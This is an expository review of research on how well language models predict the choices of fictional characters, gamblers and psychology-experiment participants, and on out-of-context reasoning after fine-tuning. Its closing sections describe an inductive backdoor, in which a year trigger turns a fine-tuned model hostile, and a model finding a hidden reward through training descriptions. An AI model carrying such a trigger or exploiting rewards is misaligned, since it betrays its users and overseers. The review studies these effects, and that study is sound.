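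The human test is too small to support much more. Six novels with three to five characters each give 18 to 30 decisions, if each character has one. On 24 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of about 18 points either way, which is more than the students' lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4o also seems to have answered different questions from the students, because its scores in the comparison are identical to its scores on the whole benchmark. The 92% is more reliable, since even with so few questions the true figure is unlikely to be below about 74%.

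### Has the model read the book?

A model may have seen the novel in training, or a review or study guide that reveals the decision. Xu and colleagues replaced the names of characters and places with placeholders, but *Les Misérables* is still recognisable from a mayor with a criminal past whose double is on trial. They also excluded very popular novels, yet their paper uses *Les Misérables* and *The Godfather* as examples.

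They based the popularity limit on a test with GPT-4o, using the number of reviews on the Chinese website Douban. Accuracy was markedly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews. Below that, it was about the same as for thirty books published after the model's training data ended, which GPT-4o can't have memorised. This is good evidence that recall adds little for obscure novels. It could still add a few points, because the thirty books contain only about 160 decisions, giving a margin of error of about seven points either way. Reviews on a Chinese site are also a rough guide to how much English text there is about a novel.

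Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR*, measured the effect of names directly. Their benchmark has 17,560 questions about what a character does next in 143 literary works, normally with names and titles removed. Restoring these raised every model's accuracy, by 0.5 to 1.8 points for models they had trained on the task and by more for the others. Names evidently help a model recall a book, but this gain doesn't show how much the model recalls without them.

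### Motives, and how much of the story the model has read

Xu and colleagues sorted the decisions by motive. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy for four of the twelve types.

| Motive | Automatic description | Passages | Both | CharMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires and goals | 58 | 31 | 61 | 64 |
| Values and beliefs | 56 | 34 | 61 | 66 |
| Puzzles and secrets | 34 | 36 | 41 | 55 |
| Intrigue and betrayal | 49 | 54 | 54 | 59 |

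For decisions that depended on the character's goals, GPT-4 did little better than chance when given only passages from the novel, but much better when given a description of the character. A description can include what the character wants, whereas with passages the model has to infer it from what the character did. So GPT-4's success on these items looks more like predicting decisions from a summary than inferring goals from behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the search found the wrong passages. The pattern was the opposite for decisions involving intrigue, presumably because a betrayal depends on particular events that a summary skips.

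*HEART-Bench* (2026) prompts models more directly to make this inference. The prompt gives a person's basic information and past experiences, with instructions to infer how that person thinks, feels and behaves before choosing one of four decisions.

An earlier version of the LifeChoice paper, *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on 1,462 decisions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.92% to 95.46% when the prompt also stated the character's motive. But the motive given for Valjean includes his decision: "He decides to turn himself in to save another innocent person". If the other motives are like that, GPT-4 only had to match a sentence to an option, and the higher accuracy would not show that it can predict decisions from goals.

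Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 40 characters, giving it between one fifth and all of the story before each decision. With only the first fifth, its predictions were mostly close to chance, and they improved as it received more of the story. Accuracy was fairly stable for decisions that came from the character's personality or values, but varied more for those that came from outside events. There were only 20 characters of each kind, so a single character changes accuracy by five percentage points, and these trends mean little.

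GPT-4's low initial accuracy is more useful evidence. Even with the scenario and all four options, it did little better than guessing, so neither a general rule such as "the hero does the brave thing" nor recall of the book can account for most of its later success.

### Scores for newer models

Sun, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (May 2026) that GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 87% on the older version of LifeChoice. They tested 100 decisions, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

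Part of the gain over o1's 65% came from an easier task. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model much weaker than o1, scored 67% on Sun and colleagues' test without special training. The model got a long biography, typically about 25,000 characters, and the example that Sun and colleagues print names both the character and the book. GPT-5.4 still beat GPT-5-nano by 27 points, a far bigger difference between models than Xu and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 may reason better about the biography or remember more books.

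Models also score higher on Gao and colleagues' benchmark than on LifeChoice. Qwen-3-32B (2025) got 78.3% right. Training raised Qwen-2.5-14B (2024) from 77.0% to 86.0%, and the trained model got 85.7% on works it hadn't trained on.

Some of the questions can be answered without knowing anything about the character. In one, a young heir is introduced to a baronet's daughter, and according to the profile, nothing is known of his temperament. The options are that he behaves agreeably, treats her with open disdain, defers slavishly to her father or presses her hand with ardent presumption. The first is correct, and the others are extreme enough to rule out easily.

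A better question is about a steward who has drawn his sword to kill a man he considers a traitor. When someone else steps between them, the steward attacks that person instead. This is a goal in the strict sense because he keeps it while changing how he pursues it. Qwen-2.5-7B predicted that the steward would shield the man he had set out to kill, while the trained version predicted that he would attack the person who stepped in. Removing the character's profile or the recent events lowered all three trained models' scores, so they use what they are told about the character.

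### Predicting the plot or the person

Victor Hugo chose Valjean's decision and prepared his readers for it. LifeChoice selects for decisions that readers have been prepared for, because its instructions to GPT-4 require every decision to have a reason that appears earlier in the text.

A reader can therefore predict Valjean's decision from his character or from the plot. They might reason that he can't bear to let an innocent man suffer in his place, or that a novelist who has spent so long on a convict's reform, and then puts the convict's double on trial, won't have the convict stay at home. Both kinds of reasoning usually lead to the same answer in a well-made novel, so a correct answer can't show which one a model used. Only reasoning from character would carry over to real people, since no author decides what they do.

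GPT-4's accuracy varied by genre, which may mean that it predicts the plot rather than inferring characters' goals. It chose correctly about 67% of the time for science fiction and 64% for romance, but only about 42% for crime and mystery. Xu and colleagues suggest that characters in the first two genres are often stock types, which a model could predict from convention. But crime writers also hide their characters' motives, so a model that inferred goals well would struggle with crime novels too.

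Changing a character's motive but keeping the plot would separate the two explanations. An edited *Les Misérables* could make Valjean a man who has lied to save himself whenever he could, and still have another man tried in his place. A model that predicts from Valjean's motives should expect him to keep silent, while one that relies on the original plot might still expect him to confess in court. Nobody seems to have published such a test on novels.

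### Scenes the novelist never wrote

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, asked how a character would act in a scene from the novel, a new scene set in the novel's world, and a scene set somewhere else entirely. They asked the same question at several stages of the character's life. In one scene, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years to ask for help. The correct response, according to the reference answers, is for Harry to refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree near the end.

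Each model wrote its own answer, and a language model scored it from 1 to 100 against the reference. The table shows the average of the four reported measures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026).

| What the model got | Scene from the novel | New scene, same world | New scene, another world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name and the chapter | 58 | 50 | 49 |
| LifeChoice-style profile | 66 | 55 | 52 |
| Account of how the character changes | 66 | 61 | 60 |

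The LifeChoice-style profile added eight points for scenes from the novel but only three for scenes in another world. Part of the benefit of retrieved passages therefore seems to come from information about the particular scene, which doesn't help predict what the same character would do elsewhere.

Models predicted decisions in new scenes better when they were given an account of how the character changes, but this makes the task easier because they are predicting from a stated disposition. For Harry, the account might say that he has moved from "Punitive Justice" to "Empathic Forgiveness", which makes it easy to predict that he helps the bully. In a smaller test, two of three models did nearly as well with just the name of the trait and the current stage as with the full account.

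The reference answers are a bigger problem. Language models wrote them with the same procedure that produced the accounts, so the accounts' advantage partly reflects agreement between two outputs of one system. Human annotators checked the accounts for the main test novels and approved 205 of 223, but nobody can look up what Harry would have done in an invented scene. Invented scenes remove the influence of the author's plot, but they also remove the true answer that the novel would supply.

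### Taking the character away

A model can also predict a character's decision correctly because most people would do the same thing. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a character's personality and motives affect the decision. They stopped 40 stories roughly 50% to 70% of the way through and had language models play the characters from there. The stories were magazine fiction from 2026 and unpublished scripts, none of which the models could identify. For 3,846 decisions, they removed the character's personality and motives from the prompt and had the model choose again.

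Six models from 2026 were tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In about three quarters of the decisions, the action a model chose without being given the personality was one the personality allowed anyway. Adding the personality led to a different choice that fit it in 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. A test of character prediction therefore needs a score for the same questions without the character, which LifeChoice doesn't report.

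When the model's own tendencies differed from the character's, the model's were usually more cautious. When the character's personality called for force, threats, theft or deception, the model chose a milder action in 20% of cases. Only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with somebody achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. Playing a character differs from predicting one, but a model with the same caution would probably underestimate how far Michael Corleone would go.

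The 7% to 18% may understate how much the characters matter. Zhang and colleagues compared actions on a five-step scale of forcefulness, so two quite different actions can count as the same. More importantly, the model could still see what the character had done earlier in the story. When the personality was removed from the start, GPT-5.5 at first inferred much of it from the world and the earlier scenes, though its answers drifted away from that personality over time. So in some of the cases where removing the personality didn't change the choice, the model may have inferred what the character wanted from what the character had done.

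## Predicting people's choices in gambles and psychology experiments

Two research groups have compared language models with large records of choices made by real volunteers in psychology experiments. One studied gambles, where the goal seems obvious because everybody would like to win more money. The other fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of 160 experiments to see how much of people's behaviour it could predict.

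### Two gambling machines

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the dataset records the share of answers for each gamble. Liu and colleagues excluded problems that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback, leaving 9,831.

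In one choices13k problem, machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95% and loses $1 with a probability of 5%. Machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95% and $23 with a probability of 5%. The *expected value* of a machine is its average payout over many plays, which is the sum of each payout times its probability:

A: 0.95 × 26 + 0.05 × (−1) = 24.65

B: 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 23 = 21.10

Expected-value theory predicts that everyone will choose A. A cautious person might still choose B, which never pays less than $21.

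Liu and colleagues asked models about these choices in three ways. They described a person at the two machines and asked which machine the person would choose, they asked what percentage of a group would choose each machine, and they asked the model to simulate a participant by making the choice itself. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one requiring an immediate answer and one with instructions to think step by step.

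The table shows the results for predicting one person's choice. The models all date from 2024, and the figures are correlations.

| Model | With people, immediate | With people, step by step | With expected value, immediate | With expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
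| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Immediate answers matched neither people nor the theory very well. Step-by-step answers matched the theory closely, especially for the stronger models. People's own choices correlated with the theory at only 0.48, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are more rational than they are. The results were similar when the models made the choices themselves.

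The squared errors in the same study show how often the models and people chose the machine with the higher expected value, because the average squared error between two yes-or-no answers is the share of problems where they differ. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o chose that machine in 97% of the problems and Llama 3 8B in 78%. The majority of people chose it in about 74%, if the human figure compares majority choices with the theory, which seems likely from the numbers. In that case, the 0.48 isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 0.61, which uses the exact share of people who chose each machine. Since GPT-4o departed from the theory in only 3% of problems, the theory alone would probably have predicted people about as well as GPT-4o did.

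### Right direction, too much confidence

The models' errors in the published step-by-step results are consistent with always naming one machine instead of estimating the share of people who would choose it. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's picks and the share of people choosing each machine, and let *s* be the standard deviation of those shares. If the two machines are about equally popular overall, a model that always names one machine has an average squared error of 0.25 − *rs* + *s*². An *s* of about 0.22 roughly fits the step-by-step results of all five models.

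On average, about 63% of people agreed with GPT-4o's pick. GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.16. A forecast that always gave 63% to the machine GPT-4o picked would have had an error of about 0.03, and a forecast of 50% for everything would have had about 0.05. GPT-4o usually picked the machine most people chose, but its predictions left out how much people vary. Under the exp(β*Q*) rule for roughly rational agents, its β was far too high. Asking for percentages helped only a little, with errors of 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4o.

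The prompt may have caused some of this. In it, the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally should calculate expected values. If so, the models predicted choices competently from the stated goal, but that goal was a poor description of what people were doing. Rerunning the experiment without that phrase would help to show how much the prompt mattered. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that removing it wouldn't change much, because models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, even without explicit task instructions. But that result is about the models' own choices, and a model could predict that other people would choose differently.

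Expected value is also an imperfect standard for these participants. They received 10% of their winnings as a bonus but didn't have to pay for losses. Suppose one machine has equal chances of winning $20 and losing $30, and the other always pays $2. The first has an expected value of −$5, so someone maximising expected value would choose the second. But the first gives an average bonus of $1.00 and the second $0.20, so someone who wants the larger average bonus should choose the first. Some of the choices that count as irrational in this comparison may be sensible, though it isn't clear how many.

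GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers had a different flaw. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to them, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model treated probabilities correctly most of the time and ignored them in a minority of cases. In the example above, ignoring the probabilities would mean averaging $26 and −$1 to get $12.50 for A, and $21 and $23 to get $22 for B, which reverses the prediction.

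In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey. Its step-by-step predictions then correlated with expected value at 0.87, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions also correlated better with real people's choices, at 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55. GPT-4o can lower its estimate of how rational a chooser is, but describing the chooser as a person wasn't enough to make it do so.

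### Choosing the black candy

Liu and colleagues also tested inverse inference, using an experiment that Jern, Lucas and Kemp published in 2017. People saw 47 choices that someone else had made between bags of candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one colour, such as black. In one choice, the chooser takes a single black candy over a bag with one red, one brown, one yellow and one blue candy. In another, there is only one bag, so taking it is no evidence of a preference.

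The first choice is strong evidence. Suppose half of all people love black candy. A black candy is worth 3 to them and 1 to everybody else, and a candy of any other colour is worth 1 to everyone. With β at 1, someone who loves black chooses one black candy over a set of four other candies with probability 0.27, and anyone else does so with probability 0.05. This choice raises the probability that the person loves black from 0.50 to 0.85. If the alternative had been a single red candy, the probability would have risen only to 0.64.

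The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices, and Liu and colleagues ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 when it reasoned step by step and at 0.65 when it answered immediately. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of candy, where people avoid what they dislike, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. GPT-4o still did poorly with step-by-step reasoning when it had to infer restaurant preferences in Gelpí and Xue's experiment. The candy task is easier because it shows each choice with all its alternatives and asks only which of two choices is better evidence.

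People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational model. So people treat others as close to rational when interpreting their choices, although their own choices between gambles are much less consistent. Liu and colleagues take the models' results on both tasks as evidence of a single assumption, that people are rational. But the candy task can't show how rational a model takes people to be. Halving β in the example lowers the two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.59, but choosing the single black candy over four others is still the stronger evidence. Someone who thinks people choose carelessly could give nearly the same ranking as someone who thinks they are perfectly rational. Predictions about gambles are much more sensitive to how rational people are assumed to be, because they depend on how often people choose the worse machine.

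A model can therefore share people's assumptions about each other and still mispredict what people do. Most writing about choices explains them, and an explanation makes a choice sound reasonable. Someone who took machine B because they were bored and clicked the second button is unlikely to write about it. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes from published text, and that people who rate a chatbot's answers during training may reward what they expect others to do rather than what others actually do. A model trained on this text and these ratings would learn how people think others choose, including their errors, and readers who make the same assumptions would find the model's predictions convincing.

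Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in choices13k, so their study doesn't show how well people do at the same task. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people's predictions of others' choices between gambles were closer to expected value than their own choices were. Human predictions might therefore show the same bias as GPT-4o's, perhaps in a milder form.

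### Newer models on gambles

The largest follow-up that includes choices13k is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tests 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Models predict the percentage of people who choose each option. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than an even split across the options. If 70% of people choose machine A and a model predicts 60%, the model is 10 points off and an even split is 20 points off, so the score is about 50.

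Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had the best overall score, 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores were highest on surveys of opinions and lower on actual choices, including choices13k. Extra reasoning made little difference, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 39.5 with a reasoning budget and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 at low effort to 29.0 at high effort. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest that reasoning produces an overly rational account of choices that people make by rules of thumb, which fits GPT-4o's results on the gambles.

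They also found that instruction tuning improves predictions where most people agree and worsens them where people are divided. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions were better at predicting lottery choices, but the base models were better by nearly ten to one in bargaining and other multi-round games, where people retaliate and return favours. Post-training seems to help only when people act sensibly, because it moves predictions towards what a sensible person would do.

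There seem to be no published results on how well the strongest models of 2026 predict people's choices in choices13k, but some recent models have been tested on how they gamble themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble in 99% of cases when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount, and in 3% when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 84% and 11% of cases. People are much less consistent, particularly about losses, where *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found their choices to be essentially random. If the newer models predict that people will choose as the models themselves do, as the 2024 models did, their forecasts will still be too confident.

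### A model trained on ten million choices

Training a model on what people did is a more direct way to correct its picture of them. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They turned each session into a plain-text transcript. One begins with instructions to choose between two slot machines and win as many points as possible, then lists the participant's choices and results in order, such as pressing C and losing 8 points, then pressing B and getting nothing.

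They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B (2024) on these transcripts to create Centaur. They used QLoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, here equal to 0.15% of the original number. The added weights were trained only to predict the participants' choices, not the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues score predictions by *negative log-likelihood*. If a model gave probability *p* to the choice the participant made, its score for that choice is −ln *p*, and a lower average is better. Giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with standard cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists have designed for particular experiments.

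| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in experiments from the training data | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first row, the researchers trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the remaining 10%. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the participant's actual choice, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one for comparison.

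The other rows are closer to novel situations. Psych-101 includes a standard task in which participants take a spaceship to a planet and ask an alien there for treasure. Centaur did nearly as well on a version with magic carpets, which is not in Psych-101 but poses the same decision in another setting. The experiment in the third row, Maggie's farm, adds another option to a task that Centaur had seen with two. The cognitive model for that experiment did little better than guessing, so Centaur's large lead is less impressive than it looks. The last row covers logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. Psych-101 contains no studies of this kind. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six more experiments unlike those in its training data.

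Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts Centaur's accuracy at up to 64%, but that figure comes from a single game in which Centaur took the role of a participant predicting other people's moves. Like the human participants, it was much worse at predicting an artificial player's moves (35%).

### Always press J

Psychologists have objected to Centaur on several grounds. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts the rest, so it never takes part in an experiment itself. This is a problem for a theory of how people think, but it is the right setup for predicting described agents, provided that Centaur uses the story's information about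 the participant's task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, doubt that Centaur predicts choices by understanding the task. When they removed the task description and left only the participant's previous choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on some tasks. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last button or alternating between two, and a model can learn these without knowing what the buttons do. When Xie and Zhu removed the previous choices instead, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models on other tasks.

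*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions with false ones in the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. The new instructions said to always answer J at the marker that opens each choice, and that this rule took precedence over all others. (Live Science describes the order as "Please choose option A".) The rest of the transcript, including the real stimuli and choices, stayed the same. Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks, and better than the original Llama did on two.

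A predictor that used the stated goal would have changed its answers. Someone whose only aim is to press J will press it whatever the stimuli are, so the predictor should give J a probability near 1. If it gave J 98% in a task with two options, and the real participants chose J half the time, it would score 0.02 when they pressed J and 3.91 when they didn't. Its average would be 1.97, far worse than guessing. Centaur scored much better than that, so it wasn't following the instruction.

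But ignoring the instruction may have led to better predictions after the first few choices. If participants are told "always answer J" and the transcript shows one of them pressing another key, that participant is disobeying. If we assume that 90% of participants obey and press J 98% of the time, while the other 10% press it half the time, then one press of the other key lowers the probability that this participant is obeying from 0.90 to 0.26, and a second lowers it to 0.01. A reader who infers goals from actions would quickly discard the instruction and go back to predicting from the stimuli and the participant's habits, as Centaur appears to have done.

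The first choice in each transcript would be a fairer test, because no earlier choices contradict the instruction. Nobody seems to have published results for first choices alone. Researchers could also recruit people who really do have a different goal, such as losing as many points as possible, and check whether the model's predictions reverse when its prompt states that goal.

Liu and Ding's other results are harder to dismiss. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks, which supports Xie and Zhu's point that much of the predictive accuracy comes from past choices. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it also used some of the rest of the text. The instructions alone made a modest difference.

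### Follow-ups in 2026

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the false instructions but had received no response when it published. They don't seem to have published a reply to the criticism either. The closest thing to a reply is a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions of people's responses by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence that Centaur learned something that carries over to new experiments, but it doesn't show whether Centaur uses the participants' goals.

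Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, come closer to answering Xie and Zhu. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. They then tested eight of these models on 27 experiments, removing parts of the prompt in stages and measuring how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

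| What the prompt contained | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with placeholders for stimuli and results | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing, so past choices alone were not enough on average. Most of what these models learned depended on what participants saw and how their choices turned out. Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two repeated-choice tasks they examined, but not for the average experiment.

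The instructions, which state the participant's goal, mattered much less. This doesn't show that the models ignore goals, because a participant's goal is often obvious without the instructions. If somebody presses C, loses 8 points and switches to B, they probably want points. But the models might equally have learned that people switch after a loss, without representing what the points are for. A model that infers goals and one that has only learned such patterns predict the same choices in experiments like those in the training data.

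New experiments should reveal more of a difference, and the smaller models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned did poorly on them. All fourteen beat the best untuned model on the training experiments, where one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but only three beat that untuned model on 18 new experiments. Larger models transferred much better than smaller ones, which may be why Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, improved on new tasks. On *SimBench*, however, Centaur did worse than a version of the same Llama model with ordinary instruction tuning, scoring 8.5 compared with 16.6.

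Predicting the next choice well also doesn't guarantee that a model can simulate a whole session realistically. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur play the participant, with each choice following from its own earlier ones. In a task where the better option changes partway through, it sometimes never switched. On a card-sorting test from outside its training data, it made more errors than people do from sticking to an old rule, and a specialised model predicted people better. A model that pursued the participant's goal should notice that the old choice was no longer the better one.

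### Describing the participant

Some of the experiments in Psych-201 recorded facts about each participant, such as age, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. When Binz and colleagues (2026) put these facts before the transcript as a short interview, predictions of that person's choices hardly changed, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The effect was just as small in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. So models seem to gain very little from such descriptions of real people. These descriptions may be less useful once a model has seen many of the person's choices, but it wouldn't have those choices when predicting the behaviour of someone new.

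A better description would be the person's behaviour in another situation, as with Mara's walk past the café. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across several experiments, so neither can test whether a model can predict choices from such a description. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a new dataset to train a model with 8 billion parameters to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. Some of the tests leave a whole task out of the training data.

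## Models fine-tuned on descriptions of an agent

In the tests so far, the prompt describes a person and the model predicts what that person will do. The description can also come from the training text. For example, a model can predict what Napoleon would have thought of a battle plan even if the prompt contains nothing about him except his name. To study this in a controlled way, researchers invent an agent, fine-tune a model on text about it, and then test the model in a new situation without repeating the description.

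This requires out-of-context reasoning, a term Evans (2026) explains in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*. A model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that needs reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the prompt. One of his examples is asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and requiring an immediate answer. He says researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the answer, so they look for questions that nobody is likely to have asked before.

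### A chatbot called Pangolin

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its dialling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned base models on statements about these chatbots, without examples of the chatbots' replies. Each test prompt gave a chatbot's name and an input, such as a question about the weather, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply.

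The table shows the average accuracy of the largest GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning text | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 300 copies of one description per chatbot | 6% at most |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus example replies from three other chatbots | 37% |

The example replies in the last row came from chatbots that were not in the test. The model could learn from them that a statement about a chatbot helps to predict its replies, but not how Pangolin replies. Without the paraphrases, these examples didn't raise accuracy above the 2% baseline.

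ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". It isn't clear why they are necessary, but a related finding suggests a reason. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence saying that a man was mayor of a town doesn't produce his name when asked to complete "The mayor of the town was called". A model trained on copies of one sentence seems to learn how to finish that sentence, while one trained on varied wording seems to learn something closer to the fact.

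Accuracy rose with model size, from 10% for a GPT-3 with 0.4 billion parameters to 14%, 29% and 37% for larger ones. The smallest models learned to recall the descriptions as well as the large ones did, but were much worse at acting on them. SimpleToM found a similar gap in models that could say what Mary was unaware of but didn't use this to predict her actions. Some of the improvement with size comes from greater skill at the tasks, since larger models also do better when the instruction is in the prompt.

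The 37% average combines very uneven results. GPT-3 always succeeded as Quokka, which only repeats a fixed phrase from its description. It gave the correct opposite about 70% of the time and the correct dialling code about 60%, but almost never succeeded at the other four tasks. Without Quokka, the average is about 25%.

Pangolin is the usual example in later accounts of this work, including those by Marks and colleagues and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). But on the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 never answered in German. GPT-3 models did answer in German on most inputs with one particular wording of a harder version of the test. The prompt in that version mentioned only the company that makes Pangolin, so the models had to combine two training documents, one about who makes Pangolin and one about what it does. The result depends heavily on the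 wording, and the best average over all seven chatbots in that version was 9%.

A tendency this weak can still affect later training. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for writing in German. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. The model soon answered in German 88% of the time, while a model that wasn't fine-tuned on the descriptions didn't discover the larger reward.

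None of this tests whether the model infers goals, because "answers in German" describes a habit. If the descriptions had said that Pangolin wants its users to learn German, the model would have had to infer how Pangolin would respond to a complete beginner, who might need an explanation in English first. A model that had learned only the habit would answer the beginner in fluent German.

### When descriptions and examples disagree

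In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) on statements about an assistant that conflicted with its behavior in example conversations. In the conversations, the assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses questions about body parts. The statements said that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never appeared in the conversations.

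The statements made the model more likely to begin its answer to such a question with "Sure" rather than "Sorry", but only slightly. The average shift was 0.58 in log-odds, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.8%. (Meinke and Evans say 3%, but that would take a shift of about 1.1.)

In another experiment, the examples were profiles of teachers. The European ones were 80% male and the African ones 80% female, or the reverse. There were also statements that nearly all the teachers in a country such as Italy were women, though the profiles included nobody from that country. The average shift would raise the probability of a woman from 20% to about 30% for the largest GPT-3 and about 52% for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 90% if the models had followed the statements fully. Meinke and Evans describe the effects of statements as small, which is true of the medical questions and GPT-3,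 but less so of Llama 2.

These shifts could come from the word "female" appearing near "Italy". To check, Meinke and Evans asked about capital cities instead of countries, named only cities in the statements, and replaced "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women". The shifts shrank but mostly remained, so keyword matching can't fully explain them.

Unlike Berglund and colleagues, they found little benefit from size. The shift for GPT-3 grew from 0.31 with 0.4 billion parameters to 0.52 with 175 billion, and Llama 2 7B had a larger shift than the 13B version. This test was easier for the models because a small change in probability counts as an effect, whereas in Berglund and colleagues' test a model playing Pangolin still scores zero if it is only slightly more likely to speak German.

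### The Terminator in 1984

Berglund's chatbots were unknown to the model before fine-tuning. Famous characters can produce more dramatic results, but these are harder to interpret because the model already knows the characters. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, who protects people. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out and is set, the model took on the hostile goals of the Terminator in that film.

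The model could have copied a style, recalled a famous character or inferred a goal. Copying the style of the training examples can't explain the hostility, because the examples were all benevolent. A general drift towards villainy can't explain it either, if the model stays benevolent when the prompt gives other years.

Recall explains the result well. Only a reader who knows the films would connect 1984 with a hostile Terminator, and the model was certainly trained on text about them. It did have to infer whose goals it was learning. But once it had recognised the Terminator, it could recall what he wants in 1984, just as a model can recall what Valjean does in court. It didn't have to work out a goal from anyone's behaviour.

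An invented robot would be a cleaner test because the model could not rely on what it had learned about a film. The training text could describe what the robot does in several situations without stating its goal, and the test could use a new situation where the same goal requires different behaviour. If the model predicted that behaviour, it must have inferred something from the descriptions.

Marks and colleagues predict that each fine-tuning example makes a model more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. This is inverse inference, as in the example of Mara walking past the café, but with training adjustments in place of Bayes' rule. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

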